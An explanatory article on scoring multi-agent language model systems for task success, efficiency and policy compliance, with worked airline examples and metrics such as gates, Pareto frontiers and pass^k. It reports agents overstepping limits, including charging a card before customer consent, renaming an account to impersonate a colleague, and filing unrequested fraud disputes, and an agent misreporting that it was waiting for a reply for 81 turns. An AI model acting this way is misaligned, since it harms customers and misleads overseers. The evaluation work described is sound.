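# Evaluating multi-agent language model systems on task success, efficiency and safety

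## Scoring a whole conversation instead of a single answer

A multi-agent language model system is a group of programs that work on a task together, each running on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each program, called an agent, reads the situation, decides on a step and takes it. The agents usually have separate roles and coordinate by messaging each other. *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes such teams for travel planning, mortgages and software development, in which a supervisor assigns work to specialists and reports back to the customer.

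Agents act on the world through tool calls, which are requests to another program, for example to search flights or charge a card. A run, sometimes called an episode or trial, is one complete attempt at a task. Its trace, also known as a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is whatever the run leaves changed in its surroundings, such as the bookings in a database.

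A grader can score a single answer by comparing it with a key. A run is harder to score because even its last message may be misleading. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends by announcing that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Evaluators therefore examine the outcome and the trace separately, and ask whether the agents did the job, what resources they used, and whether they broke any rules along the way. The written rules for a task are its policy, and an action or statement that breaks one is a violation.

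Scoring whole conversations instead of separate subtasks can change the results a good deal. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests single agents on a user's request and its follow-ups. The best of nine models completed 69.6% of the separate subtasks, but no model completed more than 39.8% of the full dialogues.

### A worked example

Suppose an airline customer wants to move a Friday flight to Saturday. A supervisor, a flight agent and a payment agent handle the request, and only the supervisor talks to the customer. The policy forbids charging a card before the customer agrees to the amount.

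The supervisor passes the customer's request to the flight agent, which looks up the booking and searches Saturday's flights. The search returns two flights with their fare differences, but the flight agent reports only the departure times, and the supervisor relays those. The customer picks the nine o'clock flight and asks what it costs. The supervisor forwards the question to the payment agent, which gets a quote of €80 and immediately charges the card before reporting the price. The supervisor tells the customer the price and asks whether to go ahead, and the customer agrees. The supervisor then tells the flight agent to change the booking. The flight agent does so and reports back, and the supervisor confirms the change to the customer.

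The trace contains 3 customer messages, 3 replies, 6 messages between agents and 5 tool calls. The final state is exactly what the customer wanted: a seat on the nine o'clock flight and one charge of €80.

The run therefore scores 1 on success and raises the success rate, which is the share of runs that reach the task's goal, regardless of what happened along the way.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) measures efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest successful path by the length of the path the agent took. The agent made five tool calls, but four would have been enough because the flight search had already returned the fare difference, so the quote was unnecessary. Its efficiency is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. In a real task, someone has to work out the shortest path, which is often harder than in this example.

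The run fails on safety because the €80 was spent before the customer agreed to pay it, so a refusal would have come too late. This makes the run an unsafe success, meaning one that reaches the goal but contains at least one violation. It does not count towards the safe success rate, which is the share of runs that reach the goal with no violation. A scoring rule may also include a gate, which gives a run zero if it fails a required check, however well it did otherwise. With a gate on consent, the rebooking would score zero.

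*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between task completion and policy-compliant completion. It adds safe termination, in which the agents stop or hand over to someone else as their instructions allow. If the customer had refused the price, the agents would have been right to leave the Friday booking alone, but a success rate that counts only changed bookings would record this as a failure.

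A tester can catch the early charge with an assertion, a statement about the run that must be true for the run to pass. Shu and colleagues use assertions for scoring. Here, the assertion would be "the customer agreed to the amount before the first charge". Code can find the charge in the trace, but deciding whether the customer's words amount to agreement often takes a person or a model grader (also called an LLM judge), a language model that reads a trace and scores it. Anthropic advises using code where possible and model graders where necessary.

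One run is weak evidence of how well a system performs, because the same agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a single run succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. For an airline rebooking flights, pass^k matters more, because every customer expects the rebooking to work.

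### What the final state leaves out

Correct results sometimes come from poor work. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which a single coding agent produced a program change that passed its tests. It classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, went round in circles or skipped checking its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. A run counts as "lucky" if its process score falls below a chosen cutoff, so the percentage depends on that cutoff. It is also not a rate of unsafe success, because an agent can work badly without breaking any rule.

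In the rebooking, the trouble began well before the charge. The flight agent left out the fares, so the customer had to ask for them, which forced the supervisor to involve the payment agent when no payment was due. Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. A language model annotated the runs, and the paper reports no check of its agreement with human annotators on the same protocol. In 59% of the 88 runs, however, the model placed the origin within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked.

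Every run in that sample failed, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a team recovers from a bad start. Teams can recover, though. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between agents that pass on another agent's error, agents that correct it, and agents that override another agent's correct answer. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that a score for the final answer hides these differences.

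Failed runs also differ from one another, because the effects of an agent's actions persist. Wang and colleagues cite a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An outcome score rates this run the same as one in which the agent did nothing, even though the account is still renamed and resetting the agent's memory would not change it back.

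### Counting the length of a run

That run contained 98 agent actions and lasted 22 minutes, but it made only two changes outside the agent: the new account name and the misdirected message. Any of these three figures could be used as its length, depending on what one wants to know. The length of the rebooking is ambiguous in the same way, on a smaller scale.

| What counts towards the length | Rebooking |
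|---|---|
| Exchanges, each running from a customer message to the reply | 3 |
| Messages between the customer and the team | 6 |
| All messages, including those between agents | 12 |
| All messages and tool calls | 17 |

The literature uses the word "turn" for several of these counts and for others. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a turn begins with a user's query and ends with the agent's reply, and the tool steps inside it are counted separately. OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents* also treats everything up to the final answer as one turn, including tool calls and handoffs between agents. Under both definitions, the rebooking would have 3 turns.

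Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts each pass through the loop in which the model produces output and the tools run as a turn. In its example, a request to fix failing tests takes four turns, although the user writes only once. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) includes user utterances, assistant responses and tool activity in its count, which comes closest to the 17. In *ClawMark* (2026), a turn is a whole simulated working day, so the entire rebooking would fit into one.

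The definition of a turn can change whether a conversation passes. Under a ten-turn limit, a common kind of efficiency rule, the rebooking passes if a turn is an exchange or a customer-facing message, but fails if messages between agents also count as turns.

Token counts also depend on which figure is used, though they seem to be a firmer measure. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them. In Anthropic's toolkit, the main usage figure covers only the main agent's loop, and a different field gives the total including subagents. Using the main figure for a team of agents therefore understates its token use and cost.

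Time can be broken down in a similar way. In Shu and colleagues' travel-planning tests, one team's supervisor spent an average of 13.75 seconds per turn communicating with other agents, while the user waited 31.46 seconds for a reply, which includes the time the specialists took. Agents that work in parallel can also shorten the wait without reducing the number of messages or tokens.

Any of these numbers can be read more fairly against a single-agent baseline, in which one agent has the same task and tools as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, express a team's overhead as its excess over that baseline, divided by the baseline. If a single agent made the same five tool calls and exchanged the same six messages with the customer, its run would have a length of 11 against the team's 17, an overhead of 55%. However, a long run may mean either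 a hard task or a bad attempt, since Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

### Comparison with one recorded sequence

An obvious way to grade a trace is to record one correct run and compare every later run with it. For example, the recorded tool calls might look up the booking, search flights, request a quote, charge the card, and change the booking, in that order.

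A run in which the flight agent searches before it looks up the booking, and the payment agent waits for the customer's consent, has nothing wrong with it. But compared with the record position by position, it matches on only three of five calls. A run that skips the needless quote scores even lower, because every later call moves up one place. The run with the premature charge matches on all five, because the customer gives consent in writing and a list of tool calls doesn't include what the customer writes.

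Real tasks often allow this sort of variation. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that agents may make independent read-only calls in any order, and that settings such as the maximum number of search results can differ between equally good runs. Anthropic reports that tests for a fixed sequence of tool calls proved too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

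Chuang and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only the final state, which treats all correct paths equally. But this also scores a run with the premature charge the same as a correct one, unless the tester describes how the agent should behave, as their scenarios do. Sahoo and colleagues still compare against earlier runs, but they merge several successful ones into a branching map of known good routes. They required at least five successful runs per task, which 47 of their 60 tasks had. They attributed 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes to a valid but unusual approach, so scoring against a merged map still penalizes some legitimate work.

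*TIER* (2026), a scoring method for training agents, uses no reference run. It checks properties such as whether each call has the right format and executes, and whether the answer is correct. It gives equal credit to different orderings and to equivalent tools. This would be nearly enough for the rebooking, where most steps can happen in any order. The tester needs to add only a check that consent comes before the charge.

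### One agent with a simulated user, and a team

The customer in such tests is usually a simulated user, a language model that follows a hidden instruction. Much of the evidence on scoring whole runs, including that from τ-bench, comes from one agent talking to a simulated user. The agent and the simulated user are not a team, which has several agents that communicate over a shared task. Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one with a single locus of reasoning, which includes an agent that uses tools or reviews its own work. Shu and colleagues let their supervisor address the user as if the user were another agent, but only as a convenience of the messaging system. The user has private aims, and the test is meant to grade the agents, not the user.

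The simulated user still affects the result. In *ToolTurns*, it bases follow-up requests on the conversation so far, so two agents that receive the same opening may soon face different questions. Chuang and colleagues gave their simulated user three personas and found that the more difficult ones caused more failures on the user's side and more invented facts. They ran their main tests with the easiest persona so that failures would mostly be the agent's own. In the rebooking, the same early charge would have been permitted if the customer had opened with "the nine o'clock, and anything up to €100 is fine."

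Most of the method for testing a single agent also works for a team. Evaluators can still inspect the final state and check the same tool calls against the policy, and they still need to repeat runs. To the customer, a team looks like a single agent because both receive messages and send replies. A badly built simulated user will distort both kinds of test.

A single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, whereas the members of a team, as Kim and colleagues stress, must compress what they know into messages. The lost fares in the rebooking are a small case of this. Wang and colleagues found a cruder case in 10 of 59 failed runs by teams of one design, CaptainAgent, where the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted task and the agents who did the work never received the real question. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) adds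 redundant and conflicting actions to the failures that may not show up with one agent, so its unit of evaluation is the joint trace of all agents, including their messages to each other.

Blame also becomes harder to assign. The payment agent made the charge, but perhaps the supervisor's message left it unclear whether a quote or a payment was wanted. Adding agents can also help, since one may catch another's mistake. Kim and colleagues found that teams did far better than a single agent on some tasks and far worse on others. If one agent breaks the policy in 10% of its runs, a team built from the same model might break it more or less often, and only testing the team can show which.

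## Mathematical ways to combine success, cost and safety

Suppose an airline tries out three teams of agents for rebooking flights and gives each team the same 100 requests. It counts every message as a turn, including messages between agents. The results, invented for this example, are:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 85 | 70 | 72 |
| Successful runs that contain a violation | 25 | 5 | 7 |
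| Runs with no violation, successful or not | 70 | 94 | 90 |
| Average turns per run | 12 | 20 | 14 |

Team A completes the most rebookings in the fewest turns, but it breaks the policy in 30 runs. Team B breaks the policy in only 6 runs, but it is slow and fails 30 times. Team C lies between them on success, compliance and speed. The airline could compare the teams in three ways, which do not all favour the same team. It could take a weighted sum of the measures, give no credit to runs with a violation, or keep the measures separate and discard a team only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

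### Weighted sums

For a weighted sum, the evaluator puts every measure on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If the airline gives success a weight of 0.6, and compliance and efficiency 0.2 each, with efficiency defined as 1 − turns/40, team A scores 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.79. Team A ranks first, ahead of team C at 0.74 and team B at 0.71.

The weights act as exchange rates. Here, one percentage point of success is worth three points of compliance, so a team can make up for 30 extra runs with violations by completing 10 more rebookings. Saving ten turns per run is worth just over eight points of success. The airline may not have intended either trade. Replacing the 40 in the efficiency formula with 20 would also double the effect of every turn, even though the official weights stayed the same. The result is fairly sensitive to the weights.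 If the airline moves weight from success to compliance, team C overtakes team A once compliance has a weight of about 0.35.

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed deriving the weights from users' ratings instead of choosing them by hand. It started from an earlier comparison of two telephone agents for train timetables. Agent A checked what it had heard with yes-or-no questions, while agent B included the check in its next question. Agent A succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers who compared the two could not tell which difference mattered more.

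*PARADISE* measures success by whether the right information changed hands. In the train example there are four facts to exchange: the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. The evaluator compares the facts at the end of each conversation with a key, then corrects for lucky matches using a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

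Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In invented data for 100 conversations per agent, the cautious agent got 79.5% of the facts right and the brisk agent got 59%. Chance agreement was 7.9%, so their kappas were 0.777 and 0.555. Correcting for chance makes it fairer to compare tasks that differ in how easy they are to get right by luck. However, Walker and colleagues note that pooling all the facts in one table, as they do here, underestimates chance agreement and so inflates kappa.

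Costs come in different units, such as utterances or seconds, so *PARADISE* converts kappa and every cost to z-scores. A z-score is a value's distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict how satisfied users say they are. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with 16 invented users, eight per agent, and two costs: the number of utterances, and the number of "repair" utterances spent clearing up misunderstandings. The total number of utterances dropped out of the regression, partly because it was so closely correlated with repairs (0.91). With N standing for the z-score, this left:

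performance = 0.40 N(kappa) − 0.78 N(repairs)

The cautious agent's mean performance is −0.44 and the brisk agent's is 0.44. The table of users shows why the less accurate agent scores higher. The cautious agent's higher kappa adds about 0.10 to its score, but it averages 27 repair utterances against the brisk agent's 10, which subtracts about 0.54. Even in this invented data, the difference between the agents is not statistically significant (p < .07).

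The same formula can rank a failed conversation above a successful one. One user of the cautious agent got all four facts right after 36 repair utterances, for a score of −0.82. A user of the brisk agent had a kappa of 0.19, which corresponds to one correct fact out of four, after 18 repair utterances, for a score of −0.61. Both users gave a satisfaction rating of 2, so the low scores are consistent with their reported satisfaction. People can dislike a tedious success as much as a quick failure, but an airline should still prefer the success because it has to get its passengers onto the right plane.

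*PARADISE* has no term for safety. An evaluator could add violations as another cost, but the regression would give them weight only as much as users noticed and minded them. In the rebooking example, the customer never learned of the premature charge and would probably give the team a good rating.

There is also evidence that satisfaction can diverge from success. *GAUGE* (2026) tested agents with simulated users and asked a panel of people to rate the conversations. In one configuration, a cap on the number of steps ended runs so early that none completed its task. The panel still rated these conversations 4.64 out of 7, higher than the 4.15 it gave the standard configuration, which completed 67% of its tasks. Each reply had read as helpful until the conversation stopped. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the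 PARADISE method to conversations between librarians and callers, and found that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. How often the speakers overlapped when they were not discussing the task was somewhat predictive, presumably because it reflected rapport.

The weights may not carry over to other systems either. Walker and colleagues warned against generalizing from one agent or task to another, and recommended repeating the estimation over many of both. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues later studied two working telephone agents, one for e-mail and one for train times, whose users filled in a survey after each task. Z-scores also depend on the rest of the data. Adding a third agent changes the means and standard deviations, which can reverse the order of the first two even though neither has changed.

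A weighted sum is still a sensible choice when the losses are interchangeable. For example, spending on tokens and spending on tool calls can be added together. A weighted sum also gives partial credit and produces a single number, which is useful for ranking or training systems. *ToolTurns* uses weights in its grading too. Evaluators could choose weights to suit a system they favour, but this risk is easy to reduce. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight dimensions separately by default, and requires anyone who needs a total to declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. It offers no default weights because the right ones depend on the context.

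### Safety as a gate

A gate removes the exchange rate between safety and everything else. For a single run,

safe success = success × (1 − violation)

where success and violation are each either 0 or 1. The benchmark measure called Completion under Policy works in this way. Applied to the airline's teams, the gate needs the runs sorted into four groups:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
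| Safe success | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Unsafe success | 25 | 5 | 7 |
| Failure without a violation | 10 | 29 | 25 |
| Failure with a violation | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The gate moves team A from first place to last, but the airline shouldn't rely much on this order. With 100 independent runs per team, the standard error of a difference between 60% and 65% is about seven percentage points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. The gate does remove team A's large lead in success.

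The effect can be much larger. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested single agents on simulated household tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra completed 97.5% of the tasks, but only 27.5% of its runs were confirmed safe successes.

An evaluator has to apply the gate run by run, because the average success and compliance rates do not determine the result. Suppose a team succeeds in 80% of its runs and complies with the policy in 80%. If every violation falls in a run that fails anyway, the safe success rate is 80%. If every violation falls in a successful run, it is 60%. In general, for a success rate s and a compliance rate c,

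max(0, s + c − 1) ≤ safe success rate ≤ min(s, c)

These are the Fréchet bounds from probability theory. Multiplying the two averages gives 64%, but that is correct only if violations are equally common in successful and failed runs, which there is no reason to expect. A team may break a rule to complete a rebooking, or a confused team may fail and break rules in the same run.

If the airline had published only the two averages for each team, readers could have calculated only a range for each safe success rate: 55% to 70% for team A, 64% to 70% for team B, and 62% to 72% for team C. These ranges overlap, so readers could not have ranked the teams. When the two rates add up to more than 100%, the width of the range is the difference between 100% and the higher rate. The two averages therefore give a close estimate for a team that almost always complies, but leave a wide range for a team that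 is mediocre at both.

The choice of denominator can also determine whether a safety measure appears to help or harm. Zhao and colleagues report safe success both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs whose safety could be judged. They gave the GPT-5.6 Terra agent a guardrail that predicted the consequences of its actions and blocked actions that looked dangerous. With the guardrail, safe success rose from 29.4% to 31.6% of the runs that could be judged, but fell from 27.5% to 26% of all runs.

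The main reason to use a gate is that speed and other strengths should not make up for some violations, such as charging a card without consent. A gate is also harder to exploit by doing nothing. A team that refused every request in two turns, without breaking a rule, would score 0.39 on the airline's weighted sum but zero under the gate.

However, a gate on success discards a lot of information. It gives unsafe and safe failures the same zero, so the score doesn't distinguish team A's five failures with violations from its other failures. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, criticize web-agent benchmarks for giving zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while failing the task. A simple gate also penalizes a forgotten disclaimer as much as a stolen payment, and a team that cuts its violations from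 three per run to one doesn't improve its score. So the airline should publish its violation rate next to the gated score, and use the gate only for rules whose breach makes the result worthless.

Gates also reject a run on a single wrong flag, so errors add up across checks. If ten checks each wrongly flag 1% of clean runs, and their errors are independent, together they would reject almost 10% of clean runs.

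*GroundEval* (2026) uses a method between a sum and a gate. It multiplies a run's score by (1 − v)², where v is the number of violations divided by the number of tool calls. The rebooking with the premature charge had one bad call out of five, so it would keep 64% of its score. This method distinguishes degrees of misconduct, but its penalty also depends on the length of the run. With the same charge among twenty tool calls, the run would keep 90% of its score, although the customer would be no better off. A team could reduce its penalty by making unnecessary searches.

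Raza and colleagues apply the gate to the whole system. If the rate of unsafe actions is 20% or higher, the system gets 0 on their safety scale of 0 to 4, regardless of its other safety results. If the rate is counted over runs, team A's 30% would trigger the gate, and the other two teams' rates would not. Occasional false alarms affect scores less under this rule than under a gate on every run. However, the rule creates a sharp cutoff, because a system at 20% automatically gets 0 and a system at 19% does not.

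### Separate figures and the Pareto frontier

The airline could also keep the measures separate. One team dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The teams that no other team dominates form the Pareto frontier. Choosing a team outside it means accepting a worse result on at least one measure with no improvement on the others.

On success, compliance and turns, all three teams are on the frontier. Team A has the most successes and the fewest turns, team B has the best compliance, and team C has better compliance than team A and needs fewer turns than team B. If the airline uses only safe success and turns, team C dominates team B, because both have 65 safe successes and team C needs 14 turns instead of 20. Team A has only 60 safe successes but stays on the frontier because it needs just 12 turns. However, safe success leaves out violations in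 failed runs. Team B broke the policy in 6 runs and team C in 10, so an airline that adds this count as a third measure has a reason to keep team B.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no weights. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early case for judging agents on accuracy and cost together, and drew frontiers for designs that answered questions by retrieving documents. Kapoor and colleagues later did this on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of single agents across nine models and nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. A buyer could therefore have ruled out most of the models without deciding how much accuracy was worth.

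The frontier still depends on how the evaluator measures cost. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted dollars, and in three when they counted tokens. Prices also change over time, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compares teams with baselines whose parts do not communicate, and measures six resources separately: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to external tools. The evaluator declares in advance which of these to match and never adds them together. The evaluator can credit a team with a gain over a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of every declared resource. If a baseline does as well as the team with no more of any declared resource, the evaluator rules out a gain from communication.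 Otherwise, the comparison is undecided.

A frontier for multi-agent systems has to be built by comparing complete teams. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) treats each full assignment of models to roles as one option, because the output of one role affects what happens next. A cheap model might seem good value as the flight agent but cause the supervisor to send a dozen extra messages. Picking the best-value model for each role separately would miss this effect.

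Separate figures for success and cost also show how much each one worsens for a given system. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 single coding agents with and without strict security controls, such as restricted network access. All 12 did worse on both success and cost under the strictest controls. But Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points of success while its cost rose by 167%, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points while its cost rose by 21%. A weighted sum might have given the two similar penalties, although a company with a fixed budget and one with a fixed quality target would choose differently between them.

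The frontier often doesn't settle which system to choose, as with the airline's three raw measures. Each added measure gives a poor system another chance to be best at something, however trivial. Davidovich and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna in two harnesses (software that connects a model to its tools). It solved 71.9% of 89 tasks for $13.28 with Codex and 34.5% for $12.85 with Grok Build. Neither setup dominates the other, because the one with Grok Build cost 43 cents less.

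Kapoor and colleagues deal with this case by counting every mixture of agents as an available option when they draw their frontier. They note that a user can split tasks at random between two agents, or leave some tasks undone at no cost. Sending 97% of the tasks to the Codex version and abandoning the rest would cost about as much as the Grok Build version and solve roughly 70% of the total. By this stricter test, the Grok Build version is no longer on the frontier. Mixing is harder to justify when safety is involved. An airline that split its requests equally between teams A and C would average 62.5 safe successes per 100 runs and 13 turns, but some customers would get the team that breaks the policy three times as often.

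A system can also be on the frontier only because of which cases were sampled. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) tested one workflow with two models on 50 cases. The more expensive version scored 86% and the other scored 84% at about a seventh of the cost, so both were on the frontier. On new cases, both scored 78%, so the more expensive version no longer had an advantage in accuracy.

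### Cost per safe success

On a frontier drawn with average turns, a team can also appear more efficient by giving up. Suppose a team takes 20 turns when it succeeds and 4 when it fails. With a success rate of 50%, it averages 12 turns per run. If its success rate falls to 25%, the average drops to 8.

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) compares six agent designs controlling a simulated monkey that had to move boxes to reach a banana. Each design made 100 attempts per scene. In one difficult scene, a design that made a fixed plan at the start took the fewest steps, 18.4 on average, but succeeded only 12% of the time. A design that could revise its plan averaged 48 steps and succeeded 89% of the time. The paper attributes the fixed planner's low average step counts in several other scenes mainly to giving up early.

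Failures can also bias the average in the other direction. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of agents played a game in which they had to agree on what they were describing, and failed rounds tended to be much longer than successful ones. Evaluators have to look at successes and failures separately because they can't assume the direction of the bias and correct for it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) does this for single agents that learn from examples placed in their prompts. These agents took fewer turns than the unadapted agent even among successful attempts, so having fewer unfinished runs doesn't fully explain their shorter average.

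Averaging speed over successful runs alone favors agents that solve only easy tasks, because those tasks are quicker to complete. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) therefore also compares five models on the 39 navigation tasks that all of them solved in all three repetitions. This comparison of speed is fair, but it covers only tasks that were easy enough for all five models.

Cost per success includes the failures without rewarding them. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. If attempts are independent and succeed with probability R, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get one success, and each has to be paid for. The cost is infinite for a system that never succeeds. The monkey study calculates the same quantity from another direction, as the average cost of a successful attempt plus the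 cost of the failures that precede it:

cost per success = cost of a success + (1/R − 1) × cost of a failure

In the difficult scene, the fixed planner averaged 43 seconds per attempt, while the planner that could revise averaged 254 seconds. However, the fixed planner took longer per success, at 362 seconds compared with 285. The two versions of GPT-5.6 Luna also differed clearly in cost per solved task, at about 21 cents with Codex and 42 cents with Grok Build.

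This calculation suits work that someone can check and repeat, such as code with reliable tests. It suits rebookings less well, because a failed attempt may leave behind a charge or a cancelled seat that changes the starting point for the next one. Someone also has to notice the failure before trying again. Pooling different tasks can also hide impossible ones. A team that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest has a success rate of 50%, which suggests two attempts per success, but repeating the failed tasks will never complete them. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost separately for each problem, with a human expert as the fallback when no model can solve it.

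To include safety, the airline can divide the total cost of all runs by the number of safe successes. With turns as the cost, team A needs 1,200/60 = 20 turns per safe success, team C needs 21.5 and team B needs 30.8. Team A ranks first again because this measure counts an unsafe success only as wasted effort. Team A would need about 108 runs to produce 65 safe successes, and more than 30 of those runs would break the policy. Team C would need 100 runs, of which 10 would break it.

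The airline can correct this by including the harm from policy violations in each team's cost. Let h be the harm from a run that breaks the policy, measured in turns. The cost per safe success is then (1,200 + 30h)/60 for team A, (2,000 + 6h)/65 for team B and (1,400 + 10h)/65 for team C. Team A has the lowest cost if h is below about 4.4, team C if h is between 4.4 and 150, and team B if h is above 150. Refunding an unauthorised charge and explaining it to the customer is surely worse than four or five extra messages between agents, which rules out team A. To choose between the other two, the airline has to decide whether a violation is worse than 150 turns, which further testing cannot determine.

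## Simulated conversations repeated many times

The success and violation rates in these calculations have to come from repeated runs. An airline can't ask a customer to make the same request a hundred times, so evaluators use simulated users. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at the software company Sierra, is a widely used test of this kind. It tests a single agent rather than a team, on 115 online shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks.

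### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Each task starts with an instruction that only the simulated user can see. In one retail task, the user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

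The agent has a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's database. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the agent must get the customer's confirmation before making a return. The tools enforce some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the agent has to follow the others without such checks. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The conversation runs until the user ends it or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting tool calls and replies.

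The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

score = (final database is correct) × (required information reached the user)

The first check compares the final database with the only state the task accepts. In that state, the water bottle has been returned, the refund has gone to Davis's credit card, and nothing has been exchanged. The second check searches the agent's replies for 54.04 and 41.64, the dollar savings from the return and the exchanges. It looks only for the figures, so an agent that swapped them would still pass this check.

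The comparison is fair only if the instruction leads to a single correct result. If an instruction didn't name a payment method, the simulated user might choose a different card each time, and a faultless agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore revised the instructions after trial runs. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. In a sample of 115 runs with GPT-4o, 40 still failed, four of them because of a typo or ambiguity in the instruction. Sierra has since repaired many of the tasks.

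An exact comparison of databases is good at catching unwanted changes. In a later test in the same family, Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, many models carried out the expected actions correctly but also took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. Those runs fail because the database contains a change it shouldn't.

However, the comparison can't detect missing consent. Yao and colleagues warn that a run can score 1 even if the agent issued the return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. The rebooking with the premature charge would also score 1.

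Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's prompt to test how much the score depends on it. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on the retail tasks, where common sense usually leads to the right action. A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written rules.

### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k as a counterpart to the older pass@k. An evaluator could estimate pass^k by repeatedly running a task in batches of k and counting how often all k runs succeed. Running the task n times and considering every possible group of k runs needs fewer runs.

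Let c be the number of successes among the n runs, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any particular group of k runs succeeds throughout with probability p^k. The formula averages over all the groups, so its expected value is also p^k, which makes it unbiased. For pass@k, the evaluator counts the groups that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1:

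pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a team makes eight attempts at the rebooking and six succeed. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures every group of four includes a success. Now suppose that two of the six successes are unsafe. A gate that counts only safe successes leaves four, which form only one group of four, so pass^4 falls to 1/70, or about 0.01.

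| | Runs that count | Pass^1 | Pass^4 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 15/70 = 0.21 | 1 |
| With a gate on safety | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1/70 = 0.01 | 69/70 = 0.99 |

The gate reduces the single-run rate by a third but pass^4 by more than 90%. Pass@4 hardly changes, so it is a poor measure for a task where each violation costs a customer money.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. Here it gives 0.75^4 = 0.32, while the unbiased estimate is 0.21. The unbiased estimate is still rough for a single task. With eight runs, one more success would have raised it from 15/70 to 35/70, so evaluators average it over many tasks.

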